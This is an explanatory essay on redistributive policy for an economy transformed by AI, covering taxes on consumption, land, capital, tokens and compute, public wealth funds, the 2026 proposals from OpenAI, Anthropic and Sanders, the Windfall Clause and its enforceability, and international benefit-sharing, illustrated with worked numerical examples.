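*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the taxes and payments economists have proposed. It reports Korinek and Lockwood's conclusion, from *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), that consumption taxes could raise much of the revenue while labour's share of income is falling but production still needs people.

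A constant tax on spending does not discourage saving. Someone with 100 dollars can spend it now or invest it for a year at 10%. If the government takes a fifth of whatever people spend, the 100 dollars buys 80 dollars' worth of goods now or 88 dollars' worth next year, so waiting still brings 10% more. If the government instead takes half of all income from capital, waiting brings only 5% more.

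Consumption taxes fall most heavily on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income. Under a 20% tax, a family that earns and spends 20,000 dollars would pay 4,000, or 20% of its income. A family that earns a million and spends 100,000 would pay 20,000, or 2%. But if the government divided the revenue equally between them, each would receive 12,000, and the poorer family would gain 8,000 overall.

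Trammell and Patel point out that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would let a few people end up with all the capital. An owner whose robots earn money to build more robots would pay almost nothing, however rich he became. Rich people could also delay their spending until a friendlier government cut the tax. Korinek and Lockwood think the government would have to tax capital directly if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

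Unlike many taxes, a land tax does not reduce the supply of what it taxes, and landlords cannot avoid it by moving their land abroad. But the tax cannot exceed what the land earns, because then nobody would want to own it. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income. Taxing all of it and sharing the revenue equally would give each person 5% of the average income, which would do little to limit inequality. If the economy had grown tenfold, though, that 5% would equal half of today's average income. To tax only the land, assessors would have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

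Trammell and Patel especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances does less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital would. Families could avoid the tax by giving money away early or putting it in trusts. The tax would raise less if medicine greatly lengthened lives, and nothing from an owner who never died.

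### Taxes on capital, compute and AI use

A capital tax can take part of what an asset earns or part of what it is worth. If an asset earns 5% a year, a 50% tax on the income takes the same amount as a 2.5% tax on the value. A compute tax or a robot tax applies only to that kind of capital. A *token tax* applies to the use of AI models. Customers or developers pay it on each token or as a percentage of the price.

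Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to compare these taxes. Production needs physical capital, which includes robots and compute, and thinking, which people or AI software can provide. The two are gross complements, because instructions are useless without a machine to carry them out, and vice versa. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, better software can spread at once to every machine, and the machines become the scarce input. Their owners' share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares of human thinkers and AI software fall towards zero.

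The model gives no numerical forecasts, but we can illustrate the result with the rule used earlier for machine and human work. Let K be the amount of hardware and S the amount of thinking that AI software does. Output Y then follows 1/Y = 1/K + 1/S. Suppose hardware stays at 10 while software improves, and the government taxes the income from each at 20%.

| AI thinking (S) | Output | Income from software | Income from hardware | Token tax raises | Hardware tax raises |
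|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| 990 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

A token tax could still be useful early on. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI software to be even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, and software's share of income may jump before hardware becomes scarce. Until then, a token tax that funded equal cash payments could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would. Later it would raise very little, while hardware taxes or shared ownership of hardware would keep working.

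This conclusion depends on software improving faster than hardware accumulates. If hardware in the example also grew from 10 to 990, hardware and software would each still earn half of all income, and revenue from the token tax would not shrink. Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere that capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, which fits poorly with their claim that software's share falls to zero.

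They also assume that people keep control of AI and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A holder with no rival could earn far more. In the heart-drug example, such a company's software would remain very profitable however abundant thinking became, and a tax on its sales could raise a lot of money. The model therefore fits competing developers better than a single holder.

The price of a token includes the cost of the chips that produce it, so a token tax today would fall partly on hardware. The tax would also be easy to avoid. A company that owned both a model and a data centre could charge less for tokens and more for renting its chips. A firm that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not buy any tokens.

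Governments could instead charge companies before they build compute or robots. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others in which countries agree on a limit on total compute and the number of robots. Governments would auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". A company could not avoid the charge by hiding its profits, because it would have to buy a permit first. But countries would have to agree on the limit and inspect one another's industrial zones.

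A tax on electricity would be simpler, because meters already record how much a data centre uses. It would raise less money as chips became more efficient, and it would apply to steelworks and households unless the law exempted them.

### Capital that can leave

Owners can avoid a national tax by investing abroad. They rarely move existing machines, but machines wear out, so owners only have to build the replacements in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country.

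Suppose the investor has 100 of capital in each country, earns 5% a year and reinvests all the earnings in the low-tax country. That country has 110 after one year and more than 200 in the ninth, which is close to Trammell and Patel's estimate of around a decade. If the return is 100% a year, the investor earns 200 in the first year and the low-tax country ends it with three times as much capital as the other, so a government would have months to respond instead of years.

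Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile for other reasons. Machines may become obsolete sooner, so owners would replace them more often. A factory that needs no workers can operate in an empty region, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

A global tax would solve this problem if every country joined. Large countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens have few people and therefore small economies. In an automated world, a haven that attracted enough robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel still see some hope, because AI might make tax agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

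The United States could tax AI on its own more easily than most countries, because it has most of the world's AI computing power and restricts the export of advanced chips. A country without data centres could tax its residents' spending on AI, but it could not tax most of the profits. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, foreign ownership of capital can make incomes within a poorer country more equal, but only because the country as a whole loses income.

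One response is to base the charge on where a company sells. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal by Garman under which large companies would give shares to a public fund according to their domestic sales. A company that moved its data centres to an island would still owe the shares as long as it had American customers. Another is for the public to own part of the company, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves.

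### Cash, shares or compute

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income.

A *universal basic income*, a regular unconditional cash payment to everyone, gives citizens the least. They can vote for a government that taxes and regulates companies, but they have no rights in the companies themselves. Taxpayers fund the payment, which is the same for everyone. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly 13% of American economic output. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payment would cost only 1.3% of output, but anyone living on it would have fallen far behind everyone else. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the payment to rise with income from capital, and they expect owners of capital to lobby for smaller increases.

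A *public wealth fund* holds company shares for the public. The state can then influence companies through shareholder votes as well as laws, and it can spend the dividends on services or pay them to citizens. Citizens lose out if the government that controls the fund keeps the money or uses the votes for its own ends.

*Universal basic capital* gives each person shares of their own. People can vote these shares and receive the dividends directly, so a minister who wanted the money would have to take it from millions of owners. The payments also grow with the companies, without any new law. Korinek and Lockwood see such shares as insurance because they pay most if AI replaces workers, and little if AI turns out to be a modest tool and people still have their wages.

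Shared ownership would not last if people could sell their shares. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large stakes. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital. But such a ban would also prevent a parent from selling her share to pay for a child's urgent operation.

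Governments could also pay everyone in cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why this might not be enough. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. A few owners with fleets of autonomous drones could threaten everybody, so widespread ownership protects even people who would not have paid for it. And a large fund can invest in private companies and vote its shares more effectively than millions of people with a few shares each. The third reason favours a public fund over individual shares, which give each person the strongest legal rights but may give the public less influence.

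People could also receive compute. Altman suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2026 policy document treats access to AI, like literacy and electricity, as necessary for taking part in the economy.

If a country's data centres had 34 million chips, each of 340 million people could use one chip for 2.4 hours a day. Someone might use this time to run an AI agent, or rent it out at 2 dollars an hour and receive about 1,750 dollars a year. The owners of the data centres would pay for this, unless the government bought the time from them. People would need a right to a share of the country's total compute, because a few hours on today's chips would soon be worth little. If Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware will become the scarce input, this share would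 be valuable. But its value would depend on the data centre's operator honouring each person's claim, and on the developer letting people run a good model.

In the most extreme case they consider, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machinery and a switch that can turn it off. Citizens could then stop production, as strikers do. Trammell and Ho mention the danger of attaching such switches to important infrastructure, and use the idea mainly to illustrate what strong control would mean.

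### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI released its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The document proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares. The fund could buy shares in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, 2026). The document also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners. It left policymakers and AI companies to decide how to finance the fund, and OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

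A more specific offer became public in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Ekonomist's *Sam Altman'ın Washington hamlesi* calculated that the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, which could pay dividends to citizens. It wanted its main competitors to do the same. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed Congress's approval.

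Anthropic's framework, published in June, links its proposals to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would extend the investment accounts that it already opens for newborn children, with the aim of eventually covering all working-age adults. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies.
- At about 10%, it would pay unemployment benefits for longer and help people whose benefits had run out.
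- Above any level on record, it would need lasting ways to replace wages. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, levies on tokens or compute, a basic income and public wealth funds as candidates, but is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them.

In the essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei wrote that a basic income could be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for work, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for it.

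The accounts have to start early to be worth much. At a return of 7% a year, 1,000 dollars grows to about 3,400 dollars after 18 years, which would not replace a salary for long. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts could not compensate people who lose their jobs soon. The problem also might not show up in the unemployment rate, because people may accept much lower pay or stop looking for work. Anthropic therefore wants governments to track wages and labour's share of income as well.

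Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest, with a bill introduced on 18 June that would make large AI companies hand over half of their shares (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He argues that the public should own part of AI because it is built on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people (Common Dreams, *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'*, 2026).

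The levy would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares and use their voting rights to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), the fund would pay citizens 5% of its value each year, and further gains would go to health care, education and housing.

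| Proposal | Where the money comes from | What people would get | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Left open | A stake in AI companies and other firms | Published for discussion in April |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | Shares that AI companies donate | Possibly a dividend | Early talks in July |
| Anthropic's framework | Government budgets and possibly shares in AI companies | Investment accounts, with more support if unemployment rises | Published in June |
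| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies | About 1,000 dollars a year, and public services | Introduced in the Senate in June |

The two public stakes differ about a hundredfold in size. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $1,030 annually, and a more cautious 4% would give them about $820. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, and a 4% payout would give each American about $8 a year.

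For a 5% stake in OpenAI to pay everyone $820, the company would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the offer is either based on hype or far too small to make up for the damage AI would do. The stake has some value as insurance because it would be worth most if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, though other shareholders would still own 95% of the company.

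### Objections to public stakes

Sanders's $7 trillion figure is based on the companies' current values. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline incorrectly describes the yearly payment as monthly, objects that the bill would probably lower those values.

If a company has 100 shares worth 10 dollars each and gives the government 100 new ones, there are 200 shares worth 5 dollars each. The old owners' shares have lost half their value, but the company is still worth 1,000 dollars. Its value falls if investors expect the government to run it badly, or if they stop funding its growth because half of every future gain would go to the state. If the companies lost half their value, a 5% payout would give each American about 515 dollars instead of 1,030.

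Sanders replies that the public could not lose money even if AI shares crashed. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but anyone who relied on the payment would lose income. Futurism also objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund could reduce this risk by owning many kinds of company, as OpenAI suggests, and by paying out a percentage of its average value over several years, as the Sanders bill would.

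The fund would also need cash, but shares produce income only if companies pay dividends, and many AI companies still make losses. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year. After 14 years it would own less than half of its original shares and have fewer votes in the companies.

Founders could try to avoid the levy by keeping receipts below $200 million, splitting a business in two or starting their next company in another country. The bill deals with some of this by taxing newly issued shares, so that the government's half does not shrink as companies raise money. It also covers chip makers, data centres and robotics, which would bring in companies such as Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. Covering more companies makes the levy harder to escape, but it also takes shares from more ordinary savers. Someone with $10,000 of these shares in a pension would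 lose $5,000 in return for about $1,000 a year, while Americans with no shares would lose nothing.

The bill would also force companies to separate their AI work into independent businesses and bar those businesses from joint ventures with other firms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". A company that used AI to improve its tractors or medicines might find it hard to decide which of its work belonged in the AI business.

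Another objection to both OpenAI's small stake and Sanders's large one is that the government would regulate companies in which it owns shares, a worry among critics that Abdullahi (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety agency delayed a dangerous model and the delay cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the payment to each citizen would fall by about $100 a year. The government and voters would therefore both have a reason to want the model released.

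Governments already have a weaker form of this conflict, because they tax the profits of the companies they regulate. A fund could limit the conflict by holding shares without votes, or by spreading its money over the whole economy. The American government took no board seats when it acquired nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025. But passive ownership would defeat much of Sanders's purpose, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Voting shares could also help a government pressure companies that displeased it, because four of the seven commissioners could belong to the president's party.

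Trump has spoken favourably of a public stake, saying it could be almost "a partnership with the American public". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out in June that no legal mechanism for one existed. Who held the stake would matter a great deal, because a fund that paid the government directly could, like oil revenue, free it from having to ask people for money. Giving people shares in their own names would avoid that problem.

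### The funds of Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both save part of their oil income in public funds. Alaska uses the returns to pay its residents a yearly cash dividend, while Norway spends them through its ordinary budget, on schools, hospitals and other services. Trammell and Ho therefore see Norway's fund as closer to *universal basic services*, in which the state provides what people need instead of giving them money to buy it.

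Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Residents have received a dividend almost every year since 1982, and everyone gets the same amount regardless of age or income. Because residents can see what they receive, they have a personal reason to defend the dividend. But it competes with schools for state money each year.

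Norway's fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it estimates at about 3% a year. The fund is also limited to 10% of the votes in any company. These rules keep a fall in one company or in Norway's own economy from ruining the fund. Because the fund invests abroad, the government also rarely regulates the companies it profits from.

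An American AI fund could not easily copy this, because most of the leading AI companies are American, but other countries could. Norway's fund already owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians receive some of the income from AI even though their country has no leading developer.

Both funds also had an easier source of money than an AI fund would have. Oil companies cannot move an oil field to another country, and both governments owned much of the oil before anyone pumped it. A government that wants half of an existing AI company has to take it from its current owners.

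Alaska's dividend has also proved less secure than the fund's savings. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the funding for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled for the governor because the constitution protected the fund's savings but did not guarantee anyone a dividend.

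## Whether the holder would keep a promise to share

A promise to share the income from a superintelligent system could be even less secure than Alaska's dividend, because the holder might be richer than any government that tried to make it pay.

A company with little chance of building a superintelligent system gives up almost nothing by promising to share half of the profits. If it succeeds, keeping the promise could cost it trillions of dollars a year, and the people it promised to pay may have no way to punish it for keeping all the money. A promise is a *credible commitment* only if the promiser will still want to keep it when it comes due, or if someone will be able to force them to. States' promises have the same problem, because a new government can cancel its predecessor's promises and foreigners can rarely force a powerful country to honour them.

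### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to get companies to promise to share their profits while the promise still costs them little. A company that signed would be legally bound to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The duty depends on yearly pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary growth would not trigger it. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of about 1% of world output as a windfall.

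Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. The table applies it to their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Part the company gives away | Its profits in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
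| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would give each person $49. If it all went to the world's 700 million poorest people, each would receive almost $700 a year, or nearly $2 a day.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its profits passed about $120 billion a year. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

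The schedule also raises much less money if several companies split the windfall. One company with profits of 5% of world output would give away about 16% of them. Ten companies that each earned 0.5% would have the same combined profits but give away less than 1% of them.

### Why a company might sign

The directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, judge a decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They reduce future payments by 10% for each year of delay and estimate an expected cost of about $650 million, which is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of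 2015 gave in cash that year.

"The Windfall Clause" compares the clause to stock options. In 2005, investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, and the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion. The options would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company if anyone had known what they would be worth, but they were reasonable at the time.

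A company that signed a promise to share might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the public good. Governments might also be less likely to seize the company or tax it heavily. Fear of seizure has prompted generosity before. A Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo made huge profits from the atomic bomb project, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

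These benefits would start immediately, while the payments might never come due. But the promise becomes more expensive as the system gets closer. By the same method, a company with a 50% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in five years, would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion. Its directors could no longer tell a court that the promise was cheap. The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the least reason to sign, and the leading developers are much closer to earning one than they were in 2020.

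Investors might also prefer a rival that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay in shares instead of cash, and give new investors a prior claim on its profits.

### How signing could make a race safer

A company might also sign because it fears that a reckless rival will cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner's level is the chance that its system avoids a disaster, but a higher level slows a company down.

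In an example of such a race, each side values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The leader is far enough ahead to be 0.2 safer than its rival and still tie with it.

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2. The rival would then have about a 20% chance of a prize worth 1. This is no better than staying behind, which gives it a 40% chance of the 0.5 it gets if the leader wins. If the leader were any safer, the rival would gain by overtaking.

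Now suppose both companies promise to donate about 65% of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donates it. Each company then values its own safe win at 0.87 and its rival's at 0.70. The rival has so little to gain from overtaking that the leader can be almost completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.70, even though the winner gives away most of the prize.

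Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous. In one typical case with two companies, both would benefit from pledging the entire prize as long as a donated dollar was worth at least 60 cents to them. Companies that learn who is ahead would usually still prefer to have the clause, except for a leader so far ahead that it could be completely safe anyway.

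Bova and colleagues conclude that the clause is highly credible, but their result covers only companies' reasons to stay in the agreement during the race. Once the leader has won and avoided a disaster, it has already benefited from its rival's restraint. It gets 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. The model assumes that the leader pays. It also assumes that every competitor signs, which would be hard to arrange between American and Chinese companies.

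### Whether the winner could avoid paying

A company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by applying it to the whole corporate group. If the company instead sold its system to an outsider, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe part of it.

The company could still sell an early version before anyone realised how valuable it would become. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a court would not force the company to break its contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. The court could award damages, but a judge who considered an AI windfall "remote speculation" might award very little.

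Breaking the promise could then cost less than keeping it. If a company owed $488 billion and had only a 20% chance of losing in court, its expected cost would be about $98 billion plus legal fees. The author suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising shares instead of money. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares the other party could not buy elsewhere. The author stresses that an experienced lawyer should check the argument, and it may not apply in Delaware.

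Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause (*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*). That figure is too high, because under the schedule above the company would owe about $1.7 trillion in 2060 and would have no reason to spend more than that each year to avoid paying. Even so, the clause's drafters today might have a few million dollars, and they would have to anticipate every loophole the company's lawyers could later find.

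One reader replied that beyond some point, spending more on lawyers does little to change a verdict, which is reasonable if the courts are independent. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the charity that distributes the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

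Even a company that paid in full could gain power from its donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that a chief executive who chose where the money went could use it to promote political causes. O'Keefe and colleagues want the public to have a say, perhaps by electing some of the people who distribute the money or by challenging their decisions in court.

### Promises that AI companies have made

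OpenAI made a promise similar to the Windfall Clause in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In early 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues) found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold.

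OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, while it was still losing money. Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Ordinary shares were also more attractive to investors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

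Replacing the profit caps with a 26% stake gives the Foundation more in most ordinary outcomes, but less if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the caps were meant for. Suppose the caps had let investors receive $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but its stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought.

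In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company, partly because of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This suggests that governments can enforce a company's public mission while the company still needs their approval. It is weaker evidence that they could do so once the holder of a superintelligent system no longer needs that approval.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations.

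The founders' pledge is generous, but it doesn't apply to other shareholders. If the founders owned 12% of the company between them, they would be giving away less than 10% of the company. They could also choose the causes. It is too early to know whether they will keep the pledge, since most of their wealth is in a company that hasn't yet gone public. In 2004 Google made a smaller promise, to give about 1% of its shares and profits to charity, and it followed through the next year.

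### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

A government that controlled a superintelligent system might still listen to its own citizens, but people in countries without such a system could not vote in its elections. Those countries might also lose the main advantage that has helped poor countries catch up.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. Over the past half century, many of these countries have grown quickly by adopting foreign technology, and billions of people have escaped poverty. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* (2021), they warn that nothing guarantees this progress will continue.

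The clothing industry shows how automation could end this growth. Suppose the labour for a shirt costs 10 dollars in a rich country and 2 dollars in a poor one, and shipping costs 1 dollar. Companies build factories in the poor country, where workers earn wages and learn new skills. If a robot in the rich country can make the shirt for 1.50 dollars, workers in the poor country can compete only if they accept 50 cents, because shipping still adds a dollar. The poor country could buy the same robot, but it would no longer have a cost advantage large enough to cover shipping.

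Korinek and Stiglitz also warn that AI may reduce the need for natural resources, which would hurt countries that export them. They add that it may create markets in which the best producer takes nearly all the business, and that this producer is likely to be in a rich country.

A poor country could stop catching up with rich ones and still become better off, because cheap AI could provide medical advice or teaching that the country can't afford now. But its people would need income to pay for these services, or someone else would have to provide them.

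### Sharing money, access or technology

Dennis and colleagues describe three things that companies or governments with advanced AI could share with other countries. The last column of the table describes what would happen if they stopped sharing.

| What they share | Examples | What recipients gain | If the sharing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Foreign aid, a global fund or direct cash payments | Freedom to choose what they need | Income ends, but people keep what they have bought |
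| Access | Lower prices in poor countries or subsidised use | Advanced AI without the cost of building it | Services that rely on the system may fail |
| Technology | Chips, data, training or open-weight models | A chance to build and run their own systems | Existing chips and models still work but become outdated |

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, but governments often fail to deliver it. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income as foreign aid.

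Access could be cheaper to provide. In January 2025, a paid ChatGPT account cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of the average income in the world's poorest countries. A lower price in those countries would help some people, but about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access.

Sharing technology gives recipients the most independence, but it also creates the greatest danger of misuse. Recipients also need electricity and engineers, without which chips are of little use.

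Countries with advanced AI may have selfish reasons to share. They could offer access to countries that agree to follow safety rules or help enforce export controls, or use it to win customers from a rival. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) notes that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits from AI. A holder is more likely to keep a promise that serves its interests, but only while it needs the other country's cooperation.

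The same bargaining can become coercion. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in AI and then relax the restrictions in return for concessions. It could also wait until another country's hospitals and ministries relied on its system, then threaten to cut them off. A country with its own chips, or a vote in a joint international project, would be harder to threaten.

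### The promise to share vaccines

COVAX, an international programme launched in 2020, aimed to give poor countries fair access to Covid-19 vaccines. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that.

Rich governments supported COVAX but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead of COVAX in the queue for vaccines. Canada ordered enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and in spring 2021 India stopped most vaccine exports to deal with its own outbreak.

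Sharing became easier once rich countries had more vaccine than they needed. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023. But some people had already died before doses arrived a year late, and many of the donated doses were close to their expiry date.

A vaccine dose can protect only one person, so doses are more like compute than like software, which any number of people can copy and use. If chips were scarce when a superintelligent system first appeared, a government might use them for its own citizens' medical research before anyone else's, even if it sincerely intended to share.

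### How far a little goodwill would go

If world output grew a thousandfold, the holder could give away 1% of it and still keep 99%. That 1% would be ten times what the world produces today, or nearly 150,000 dollars a year for each person if divided equally among today's population.

The holder would not need to be unusually kind to share a great deal. Rich countries gave about 0.37% of their national income in foreign aid in 2023. If their output grew a thousandfold and they still gave that share, their aid would be worth about twice what the whole world produces now. A holder this rich would hardly notice the cost. This is a strong reason to think that very unequal ownership need not leave anyone poor.

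The argument is weaker in the early years. Even growing at 30% a year, output would take about 26 years to increase a thousandfold. At the start, 1% of world output would give each person only about $150 a year, and by then many people might already have lost their wages.

The goodwill would also have to last. If there were a 2% chance each year that the holder permanently stopped giving, the payments would have only a 36% chance of continuing for 50 years. Foreign aid can end suddenly even when it costs the donor little. Patients who relied on USAID, the main US aid agency, for medicine had no vote when the government cancelled most of the agency's programmes in 2025 and then closed it.

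A holder could make its generosity harder to reverse by giving people property instead of a yearly payment. A country that received power stations, machines and its own data centres would lose less if the holder changed its mind. But the country might still need the holder for repairs and newer models, and it could not stop the holder from taking the property back by force.

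## What a good distribution would give people

A holder that reliably kept its promises would still have to decide what to promise and to whom. In his talk on the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe set the goal of distributing the gains from AI optimally, but he left "optimally" undefined because it raises deep questions of moral and political philosophy.

### Income, access, a say and respect

Suppose a company holds the only superintelligent system and pays everyone in a country 60,000 dollars a year. Maria, who used to drive a bus there, can afford a flat, good food and the heart drug she needs. But the company does not let the public use the system, so she cannot ask it to check her diagnosis or help her start a business. If the company decides to cover her valley with solar panels, she cannot vote on the decision or withhold work in protest. Buses now drive themselves, and nobody relies on her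 for anything else.

Maria has an income, but she has no access to the system, no say in how the company uses it and no respected place in society.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* also distinguishes between some of these goods. Its principles, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, list shared prosperity and access to AI separately. The document calls for useful, affordable AI for everyone, but says that taking part in the economy should not depend on having the most powerful models. Maria might then get help with her diagnosis from a weaker system while the company kept the best one for itself.

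Respect is the hardest of the four to provide, because a government can pay people or give them a vote but cannot make their neighbours value them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey that asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI did most tasks. The society that guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours was chosen by 52%, and the one that guaranteed an income by 39%. People who chose jobs often mentioned purpose, identity and company. Only 27% thought their own job was good, so most were not defending the work they had. The respondents came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so the survey is only a rough guide to world opinion.

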